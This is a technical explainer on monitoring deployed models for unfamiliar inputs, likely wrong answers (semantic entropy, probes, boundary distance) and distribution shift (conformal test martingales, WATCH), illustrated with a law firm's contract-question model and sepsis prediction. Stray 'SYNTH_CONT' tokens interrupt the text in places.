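However, outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of CIFAR-10's ten classes that came from other photograph collections or had added noise and blur. Training a model to be unsure about unusual images can also make it unsure about images it would otherwise have classified correctly. A firm that wants its model to handle Australian contracts as well as English ones would face the same trade-off.

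Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A separate monitor can learn from outliers without this loss of accuracy, because training it leaves the main model unchanged. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations for BBC articles from those for general web text. Its AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance on the same activations. Hofmann and colleagues also found that examples of other text improved their monitor. Both methods depend on choosing examples that resemble the inputs the monitor will later receive.

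### How far larger models help

Larger models with broader pretraining learn more features, and some of these help to distinguish new inputs. Li and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on images of new ImageNet classes. Its FPR@95 was 83% with a small ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger model pretrained on images from across the internet. On photographs of textures, the rate was 71% with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one.

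Even with these gains, about half of the new images go undetected. Even the features of the largest model had an oracle error of more than 5% on the new ImageNet classes. In some models, part of the gain also came from the underlying network having already seen the images that were new to the final classifier. Detection improved sharply in models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the test images.

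The effect of fine-tuning on detection in language models is less clear. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning LLaMA models on familiar data improved detection. Ganguly and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning broke up the clear clusters that different subjects form in a pretrained model, making unfamiliar texts harder to spot. A firm that fine-tunes its model should therefore refit the monitor and test it on the new version.

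### Why an imperfect flag can still be useful

FPR@95 counts every accepted input from another distribution as a failure, even if the model performs well on it. BART may often be right about image captions, for example, since the task is the same as in training. Li and colleagues argue that developers should often prefer a model that handles a mild shift to one that only flags it.

Ren and colleagues tested whether their scores help to identify poor outputs. They asked people to rate summaries of BBC articles, other news, Reddit stories and dialogues. They then used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles, but on dialogues, where the model most needed checking, it was lowest, at 0.068.

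Unlike perplexity, the relative distance barely correlated with the quality of BBC summaries (0.053), but it did better than perplexity on all four kinds of text together (0.385 compared with 0.300). The researchers combined the two by converting each score to a percentile and adding the percentiles, which raised the correlation to 0.415. When the system withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores, it removed mostly Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept almost all of the news until it was withholding summaries for more than 30% of inputs.

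The same approach worked for translation. The legal texts it failed to detect were among those the model translated best, so missing them did little harm to quality. This was partly luck, since familiar vocabulary does not guarantee a good answer. For example, a model that gives the American time limit for an English contract claim is wrong even though all the words in the question are familiar.

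This kind of monitor can't be expected to catch such errors, because it doesn't check the answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts OOD scores for a different purpose, finding wrong answers in reasoning tasks.

### What "in distribution" means for a language model

The experiments above have a clear set of familiar inputs, such as BBC articles or ImageNet photographs. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is hard to say which inputs are familiar.

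Many training sets are secret, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that the data are also so broad that it is hard to find texts that are certain to be new. A language model also usually goes through several stages of training, each with its own data. Questions about medieval poetry may be common in pretraining, rare in instruction tuning and absent from a firm's fine-tuning set.

Having similar text in the training data doesn't make a model's confidence reliable. The firm's model may have been trained on thousands of pages about English contract law and still be 30 points overconfident about it. The firm would do better to compare new questions with those on which it has checked the model's confidence. These define the model's *reliable range*, the inputs on which tests have shown its confidence to match its accuracy. The firm has these questions, so it can store them as T3 stores safe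 prompts, without needing the model's training data.

The monitor must flag only the differences that matter, because every new question differs from the stored ones in some way. If the firm has checked confidence only on American contracts, the monitor should ignore a new company name but flag a change to English law. An embedding model may well do the reverse, because an American and an English question about the time limit for a contract claim are close in meaning even when the answer to one is "four years" and the answer to the other is "six". To find out, the firm can run some questions about English law through the monitor and count how many it accepts.

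## Monitors that ask whether an answer is likely to be wrong

A model can get familiar questions wrong and unfamiliar ones right, so the law firm may want a monitor that predicts errors directly. Researchers usually call this task hallucination detection. Developers build these monitors to catch unintentional errors, and the monitors give no assurance against a model that works against them.

### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

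Suppose the firm sends the model 1,000 contract questions and the model gets 650 right. One hundred concern countries whose law the firm has never checked, and the model gets half of these wrong. A perfect unfamiliarity monitor would flag exactly these 100 questions. It would catch only 50 of the 350 errors, or 14%, and half of its alarms would be for right answers. Finding the other 300 errors requires evidence about the answer, or about the model's chance of getting that particular question right.

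### Semantic entropy

One source of evidence is disagreement between repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find *confabulations*, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their method has three steps:

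1. The model answers the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A language model, or a smaller program trained for the task, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other.
3. The monitor computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose six of the ten answers give the English time limit as six years, three give it as four years and one as three years. The entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$ nats. If all ten answers had different meanings, it would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

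Entropy also reflects how the minority answers are spread, which output consistency ignores. If the other four answers all disagreed with one another, output consistency would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. The firm would need labelled answers, however, to convert entropy into a probability that an answer is wrong.

Grouping by meaning keeps different wordings of one answer from counting as disagreement, but the groups can be too fine. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others just as 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so wrongly flagged the answer.

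The version above counts answers, so it needs only the model's text. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, adds up these weights within each group before computing the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across six open models and five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and mathematics. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy requires no labelled examples, so it has no training domain that new questions could fall outside.

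The researchers split longer texts into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered every question three more times, and the monitor averaged the entropy over the questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model to check itself. A firm could check a legal memo the same way, but the number of extra answers would grow with the number of claims.

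Even for a short answer, generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them adds more. Comparing every pair in both directions would take 90 checks. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

### When the model repeats its mistake

If all ten answers say "four years", there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. The monitor then gives the wrong answer its lowest possible risk score. In the earlier example, the model gave "four years" a probability of 97%, so ten samples would all say "four years" about 74% of the time. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

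Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured output consistency with 5, 10 and 20 samples. More samples usually made consistency a slightly better guide to accuracy, but for gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 to 0.141.

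*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist when the prompt varies from those that don't, and reports that the persistent ones are harder to detect and correct. It calls the persistent errors "confabulation", which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

### Newer tests of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy did much worse in a test on newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven datasets. On answers from GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. For 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning.

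This could mean that newer models repeat their mistakes more often, but the grouping was probably part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, without checking whether the answers implied each other. Two different cheque amounts could easily have embeddings similar enough to be grouped together. On handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 for GPT-5.4, while a measure that used the same similarities without forming groups reached 0.774. The sampled answers therefore differed in informative ways that the grouping hid.

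Token probabilities helped in some of these cases. A score called TopK combines the average uncertainty about each token with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. On 200 finance and law questions answered by GPT-5.4, TopK's AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.507 for standard semantic entropy. But TopK misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample with high token probability. Among questions whose samples all fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers looked less uncertain than a typical right one. The best method varied by model and dataset, but many of the differences could be due to chance because each dataset had at most 200 questions.

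Other researchers have tried to avoid the extra computation that repeated sampling requires. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 to get a similar signal from the model's activations. It also cites newer probes for long texts.

### Probes that predict success before the model answers

Yang and colleagues trained probes to estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly before it generates any text. They distinguish this from the chance that one particular answer is right. Suppose a model sometimes gives the correct answer, "six years", and sometimes an incorrect one, "four years". A monitor with access to the answer should ideally assign high confidence to the first and low confidence to the second, but a monitor with access only to the question must assign the same confidence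 to both.

*Capability calibration* is their name for agreement between this single confidence and the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu(x)$, which is the share of sampled answers that are right. *Response calibration* compares confidence with the outcome of one answer. For the same confidences, the two Brier scores are related on average by

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{response}} = \text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

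The last term comes from randomness in the model's answers. If a model gets a question right 65% of the time and the monitor's confidence is 65%, the capability score is a perfect 0, but the response score is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. The monitor's estimate is correct, but it can't predict from the question which answer the model will give.

Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They had the model answer each training question 100 times and used the share of right answers as the target. The probe's input was the activations at the question's last token, averaged over all layers. Training on 7,473 trivia questions required about 747,000 graded answers, but ten samples per question worked almost as well and cut that number to about 75,000. Once trained, the probe needs only the model's normal pass over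 the question and a calculation that takes less computing than generating one token.

The researchers tested probes on three models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the probes were usually better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But for gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence matched or beat the probe on all seven datasets after a correction with labelled answers. Stating a confidence takes longer than using a probe because the model first reasons about its uncertainty, often for hundreds of tokens.

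### How far probes transfer

Yang and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. The table gives capability Brier scores for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with the dataset used for training in brackets. For comparison, a monitor that always gave 50% confidence would score at most 0.25.

| Test questions | Model's accuracy | Probe trained on same dataset | Trained within the domain | Trained in another domain |
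|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 49% | 0.110 | 0.334 (SimpleQA) | 0.292 (GSM8K) |
| Hard facts (SimpleQA) | 2% | 0.013 | 0.040 (TriviaQA) | 0.604 (GSM8K) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93% | 0.036 | 0.038 (MATH) | 0.138 (TriviaQA) |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 47% | 0.109 | 0.120 (MATH) | 0.132 (TriviaQA) |
| General exams (MMLU) | 70% | 0.100 | 0.249 (GPQA) | 0.121 (TriviaQA) |

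The researchers conclude that probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets within a domain but not consistently across domains. The mathematics results for this model fit this conclusion. But the probe trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than always predicting 50% would have, although both datasets test factual knowledge. Transfer within mathematics also failed for gpt-oss-20b, where the probe trained on MATH scored 0.253 on AIME.

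Some of these failures appear to come from differences in accuracy between datasets. Olmo gets 93% of the GSM8K questions right, so a probe trained on them learns to predict that most answers are right. The probe's score of 0.604 on SimpleQA implies a typical confidence of nearly 80%, although Olmo gets only 2% of those questions right. The probe trained on SimpleQA has the opposite problem because almost all the answers in its training data are wrong.

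If the probe still ranks the questions well, a firm could correct such a shift in level with labelled contract questions. The transfer tests give only Brier scores, which don't separate a shift in level from poorer ranking. Farquhar and colleagues measured ranking for a similar classifier that reads the model's final activations, and its AUROC also fell when its training questions came from a different dataset.

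Training a probe on more than one domain helps mostly in those domains. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K was nearly as good as the specialised probe on each, and for gpt-oss-20b it was better than the specialised probes on both datasets. On MMLU's general exams, it was better than either single-dataset probe for gpt-oss-20b but worse than both for the other two models. To use a probe on English and Australian contracts, the firm should train it on questions about both and test it on each separately.

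### Treating wrong answers as unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues take scores developed for detecting unfamiliar inputs and apply them to the model's answer while the model is writing it. They treat the prediction of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. The method requires neither repeated samples nor training a separate monitor.

Their better score measures how close the model is to choosing a different token. If the top token $\hat{c}$ has logit $z_{\hat{c}}$ and output weights $w_{\hat{c}}$, the approximate distance to the point where token $c$ would overtake it is

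$$d(c) = \frac{z_{\hat{c}} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Suppose the logit for "four" is 2 higher than the logit for "six". If the difference between their weight vectors has length 1, the model's activations would have to move a distance of at least 2 before "six" overtook "four". If the difference has length 4, a distance of 0.5 is enough. Considering only these two tokens, "four" has a probability of 88% in both cases, so the distance adds information. A smaller distance suggests a higher risk of error.

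Liu and colleagues made several changes to adapt the score to language models:

- The original score divides the distance by how far the activations are from their average over the training data. This average is impractical to compute for a language model, so they use the point at which the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. For Llama-3.2-3B, this is simply the point where all activations are zero.
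- A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant at any given point. The researchers therefore average the distance over only the likeliest alternatives. On commonsense questions, using 1,000 alternatives raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.692.
- An answer consists of many tokens, so they average the score over the whole response.

Liu and colleagues had two models reason step by step through commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The last column shows the best of the compared methods other than theirs.

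| Model and test | Boundary distance | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.692 | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.762 | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.729 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.680 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.742 |

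Boundary distance had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons, but its lead over the best existing method was only 0.01 to 0.045. AQuA has 254 questions, so the differences there could be due to chance. A clearer advantage is that computing boundary distance increased the time per token by only about 2%.

The comparison with semantic entropy is less conclusive because Liu and colleagues used three samples, while Farquhar and colleagues used ten. In a separate test, though, raising the number of samples from three to ten barely helped another method that compares answers. Liu and colleagues think comparing samples works poorly on reasoning tasks because two correct solutions can reach the answer in different ways. Grouping only the final answers would avoid this problem.

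The boundary score also outperformed several simple scores on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.678 versus 0.638 for perplexity. Its advantage can shrink on trivia questions whose answers are only a few tokens long. The researchers describe their approach as robust to distribution shift because it needs no training, but they chose the number of alternatives separately for each dataset and didn't measure calibration. A firm would still have to find out what score indicates a likely error on its own contract questions.

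### RMCB: reasoning in professional domains

The Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark (RMCB) tests monitors on longer reasoning in fields where errors have serious consequences. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions cover clinical, financial, legal and mathematical reasoning, as well as general knowledge and logic. A program graded the multiple-choice answers, and GPT-5-nano graded the open-ended ones.

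The monitors were trained on ten datasets and tested on six others. For law, they were trained on LEXam exam questions and tested on LegalBench tasks, so the benchmark measures transfer to new datasets in domains the monitors had already seen. The table gives results for six of the methods, averaged over datasets and models.

| Monitor | What it uses | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.279 | 0.603 |
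| PHSV | Activations, one reasoning step at a time | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| TLCC-CONV | Token probabilities | 0.178 | 0.639 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Activations, with successive steps linked | 0.150 | 0.653 |
| ETTIN | The full text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The text and its division into steps | 0.148 | 0.670 |

ETTIN had the best discrimination and ETTIN-HGA the best calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues see a persistent trade-off between the two, but ETTIN-HGA's AUROC was only 0.002 below ETTIN's, much less than the variation between models. The gap between the leading monitors and the models' stated confidence is larger. Even so, the best monitor would rank a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

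More complex ways of combining activations didn't reliably improve on simpler ones. The researchers suggest that the activations they used, which summarise whole reasoning steps, may not contain enough information about errors. The researchers left out methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, because each trace could be up to 4,096 tokens long and generating several per question would have taken too much compute.

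Calibration also varied by dataset. On the medical exam questions of MedMCQA, nearly every monitor's confidence had little relation to accuracy, although the training data for all the trained monitors included questions from another medical exam. A monitor could also be well calibrated on average and still miss most wrong answers. At the study's cut-off, ETTIN-HGA identified only 28% of them on average, while another monitor based on activations identified 52% but had a higher ECE, 0.174.

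## Monitors that watch a stream of cases for changed conditions

A change in conditions may leave every case looking normal. Suppose the law firm has corrected its model's confidence, so that contract answers get 65% confidence and 65% of them are right. Its clients then start asking about less common kinds of contract, and accuracy drops to 55%. One wrong answer is almost no evidence of the change, because 35% of answers were wrong before it and 45% are wrong after it. But over 1,000 answers, the expected number of errors rises from 350 to 450. Chance alone would typically move the actual number by about 15, so 100 extra errors would be clear evidence of a change.

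The firm would rather not wait for 1,000 answers, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If it tested each week's answers separately, with a 5% false alarm rate, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows that repeating a single test as data accumulate causes the same problem. In the paper's simulation, a standard confidence limit with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked repeatedly. Making each check stricter fixes this but delays detection. The methods below are valid however often the firm checks.

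### The conformal p-value

The monitor first measures how strange each new case is compared with a set of reference cases. For a model that predicts a number, the strangeness score $v$ can be the distance between prediction and outcome. For the firm's model, it can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, as in the earlier example of conformal prediction sets. If $k$ of the $n$ reference cases have a higher score than the new case, and no scores are tied, the *conformal p-value* is

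$$p = \frac{k + u}{n + 1}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the firm has 99 reference questions and four of them have higher scores than the new one. The p-value then lies between 0.04 and 0.05, which means that the new question is stranger than almost all the others.

If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model starts making worse predictions, small p-values become more common.

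### A bet against "nothing has changed"

A *test martingale* combines the p-values into a running measure of evidence. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. After each case, the monitor multiplies the stake by

$$1 - (p - 0.5) = 1.5 - p$$

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If all p-values are equally likely, the factor averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A large stake is therefore evidence of a change. Twelve p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the stake to 86, and a thirteenth raises it to 125.

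The evidence can also come from p-values that look ordinary. Suppose that after a change the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so no new case ranks among the least strange fifth. A p-value of 0.3 or 0.6 would not attract attention, but the stake would typically pass 100 after about 64 cases. A single strange case has little effect, since even a p-value of 0 only multiplies the stake by 1.5. For this reason, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends martingales for finding lasting changes rather than isolated outliers.

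If the firm raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%. To see why, suppose the chance were 2%. A gambler who stopped playing on reaching 100 would then have an average of at least $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, twice the starting stake, which is impossible in a fair game. The general rule, known as Ville's inequality, is

$$\Pr(\text{the stake ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

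It sets no time limit, so the firm can check after every question for years without raising the risk above 1%.

This guarantee assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same cases is equally likely. Real streams often break this assumption. If one client sends 30 questions about the same unusual contract, they may all have small p-values and trigger an alarm, even though the firm's work over the year has not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a similar risk for monitors of forecasting models. Successive forecast errors can depend on one another, which can make the monitor's scores dependent too.

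### Slow detection after a long quiet period

Standard test martingales add every new case to the reference set, so after a change, the changed cases become part of what counts as normal. If the firm has 100 reference questions when conditions change, half the set will come from the new conditions after another 100 questions. The p-values then drift back towards an even spread, and the stake may stop growing before it triggers an alarm.

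A fixed reference set avoids this, but introduces another problem. If the reference questions happen to be slightly too easy, new questions will always look a little strange, and the stake will grow without any change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method that charges a small fee for every bet to cover this error. With $n$ reference cases, a fee that is large enough with probability $1-\delta$ is

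$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The stake grows steadily only if the p-values are, on average, more than $\epsilon$ away from 0.5. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is 0.14 with 100 reference cases and 0.04 with 1,000, so a mild change can go undetected if the reference set is small. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates exactly how the next rank should be distributed, given the earlier ones.

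The gambler also loses money while waiting for a change. A p-value of 0.05 followed by one of 0.95 leaves $1.45 \times 0.55 \approx 0.80$ of the stake. Under normal conditions, the simple bet above typically loses about 4% per case, so after 1,000 cases almost nothing is left. If the p-values then shifted to the range from 0 to 0.8, the gambler would need about 625 cases just to get back to the starting stake of 1.

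Liu and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the starting stake among many gamblers, who each start betting at a different case. The one who starts right after the change, at case 1,001, has lost nothing but has only about one part in 69,000 of the stake. At the growth rate in the example, that gambler would need about 150 cases to make up for the small share, compared with 625 for the gambler who bets from the beginning.

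One simulation with 1,000 reference cases tested how quickly the two methods detected a rise of one standard deviation in the average score. The earlier fixed-reference method took a median of 24 cases when the rise was present from the start, and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal cases. The new method detected 90% of the late rises within 72 cases, compared with 245 for the earlier one. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 cases for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. Some extra delay is unavoidable if a monitor limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst delays of such a monitor must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

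### WATCH: allowing for mild changes

An alarm is a nuisance if the change is harmless or the system can adjust to it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, therefore combine a test martingale with the weights that earlier helped conformal prediction cope with covariate shift. Their method has four steps:

1. It runs a main martingale on the prediction errors and a second one on the inputs alone. The second uses the distance to the nearest familiar inputs as its strangeness score.
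2. When the input-only stake crosses a threshold, WATCH starts using a classifier to estimate the weights $r(x)$, which are higher for inputs that have become more common.
3. The main martingale then counts each reference case by its weight:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i > v} r(x_i) + u\,r(x)}{\sum_i r(x_i) + r(x)}$$

4. If the main stake still grows past its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

For example, suppose half of the firm's reference questions concern American contracts and half English ones, and the model's errors are larger on every English question than on any American one. If all new questions are about English contracts, their unweighted p-values will lie between 0 and 0.5, and the stake will typically pass 100 after about 21 questions. The correct weights are 0 for the American questions and 2 for the English ones. With these weights, the monitor compares new English questions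 only with old English ones, so the p-values again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The model in this example makes more errors than before, but WATCH raises no alarm. This means that the reweighted prediction sets should still contain the right answer at the target rate, perhaps because they have grown larger. A firm that uses a single confidence estimate for all contracts would still be overconfident on the English ones.

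The two martingales together also suggest what kind of change has occurred:

| Main test | Input-only test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Quiet | Alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Alarm | Quiet | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. An increase in young adult patients would be a mild covariate shift, because the training data include many of them and their risk is easy to predict. A patient population much older than any in the training data would be an extreme covariate shift. A new microbe especially dangerous to children would cause a concept shift, because it would change the risk at a given age. The table can mislead if two changes happen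 together. If the microbe arrived along with many older patients, both tests could raise an alarm, and the concept shift might go unnoticed.

### How well WATCH works

The researchers tested WATCH on three tables of data, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials, and on two sets of corrupted images. For medical spending, they introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. The prediction sets still contained the right value at least 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH didn't, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On images with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did when the corruption was severe and affected 70% of the images.

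To measure detection speed, they introduced concept shifts and counted the cases before an alarm, averaged over 200 runs. All methods had a false alarm limit of 1%. The last column shows Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracked how often the reweighted prediction sets missed the right value.

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking missed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
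| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH raised an alarm about as quickly as the standard martingale, so its ability to adapt barely slowed it here. Both were at least three times as fast as the tracking method, probably partly because they use the size of each error, while the tracking method records only whether the set missed. Their faster alarms aren't necessarily more useful, though, because the tracking method tests whether performance has actually become worse.

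Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory behind WATCH. Its guarantee holds only if the order of earlier cases doesn't affect the next one, though which cases they were may. They call this condition *bag sufficiency*, and the first four versions of the paper left it out. In their three-case counterexample, a gambler who watches the earlier p-values can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though nothing has changed. The condition holds when cases are independent, as WATCH assumes, so the researchers say their experiments are unaffected. It would probably fail for a conversation in which each question follows from the last.

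Once WATCH starts to adapt, its p-values are all computed from the same fixed reference set. The false alarm guarantee then holds only if that set is so large that its scores match the true distribution, and in practice they match it only approximately.

None of these experiments involved a language model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) provides some evidence from a related use, classifiers that flag harmful content. At one setting, a martingale detected every change for classifiers built on encoders, which read text but don't generate it, but only 57% to 77% of changes for classifiers built on decoders, which generate text. The decoders' scores varied more under normal conditions, which makes a change harder to detect. A more sensitive setting can detect more of the changes but takes longer.

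### Testing whether the error rate has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do little harm. Their test asks whether the error rate $R_{\text{new}}$ exceeds the original rate $R_{\text{old}}$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

Here $U$ is an upper confidence limit on the original error rate, and $L_t$ is a lower limit on the new one after $t$ labelled cases. The lower limit is valid for every $t$ simultaneously, so the firm can check it after each case. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from the original conditions, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With that margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound once $L_t$ passed 17.5%.

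In tests of the method on handwritten digits, a network trained on clean images coped with several visible distortions. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although people would arguably find this change the least troublesome. A monitor that only checks whether the images look different could also flag the harmless distortions.

The same test works for any measure with a limited range, including the Brier score. But the Brier score can rise without confidence becoming less reliable, because harder questions can raise the score of even a perfectly calibrated model. The firm could track overconfidence directly by averaging confidence minus outcome, although overconfidence in one domain can cancel out underconfidence in another.

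The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so if conditions keep changing, earlier good results can delay an alarm. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on its first 1,000 cases and 30% after that. The running average takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, and its lower limit takes even longer. Starting a new test at every case avoids this delay, but it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm, rather than limiting the chance of ever raising one.

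### What standard martingales missed

Podkopaev and Ramdas also compared their approach with standard martingales in a two-class simulation. The classifier was designed for data in which 25% of cases belonged to class 1, and it made more errors as this share rose. The researchers ran each of the following scenarios 50 times.

In the first test, 75% of the cases in the stream were in class 1 from the start. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower than under the original conditions, but the martingales didn't grow because all the cases came from the same new distribution. Many of the martingales failed to detect the shift even when 100 normal cases came first.

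The researchers then changed the share slowly, from 10% to 45% in one scenario and from 50% to 85% in another. The first change was harmless and the second harmful, but the martingales behaved much the same in both. They consistently detected only a sharp rise from 10% to 90%.

These results are strong evidence against using a standard martingale alone to decide whether a model has become less accurate. The failure to detect a shift present from the start is easier to fix, because these martingales compared the stream only with itself. A monitor with a fixed reference set from the original conditions can detect such a shift, as the 24-case delay in Liu and colleagues' simulation shows, although it still can't show whether the change is harmful.

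### Late and missing labels

WATCH's main test and the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas both need the correct answers. If those answers arrive late, the monitor can process them in batches, but the alarm will also be late. Suppose the firm handles 20 contract questions per working day and its monitor needs 120 labelled answers to detect a change. If the labels arrive immediately, detection takes six working days. If lawyers learn the correct answers 30 working days later, it takes 36. If they instead check a random tenth of the answers immediately, it takes 60.

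The sample has to be random, or the monitor has to account for how it depends on the model's confidence. If lawyers check only low-confidence answers, they could miss a rise in errors among the high-confidence ones. Late labels can cause a similar bias when simple cases settle sooner than difficult ones.

Without labels, a monitor can watch the inputs or the model's confidence. In the photograph experiment by Liu and colleagues, the martingale used the entropy of a classifier's probabilities. Watching either one can give an early warning of covariate shift. But detecting a concept shift, such as the change in the time limit for contract claims described earlier, requires new labels.

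*The Premise Is the Problem* mentions two ways to need fewer labels. One is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors, and the other is to put bounds on the error rate using only a few true labels. The second model may become unreliable when conditions change, as some of the probes in the previous section did, so a small random sample of labelled answers would still be a useful check.

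### Sepsis prediction in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why the starting conditions matter. It uses patients' electronic records to warn hospital staff about those at risk of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Part of this range may come from differences in how researchers scored a model that updates its predictions throughout a hospital stay.

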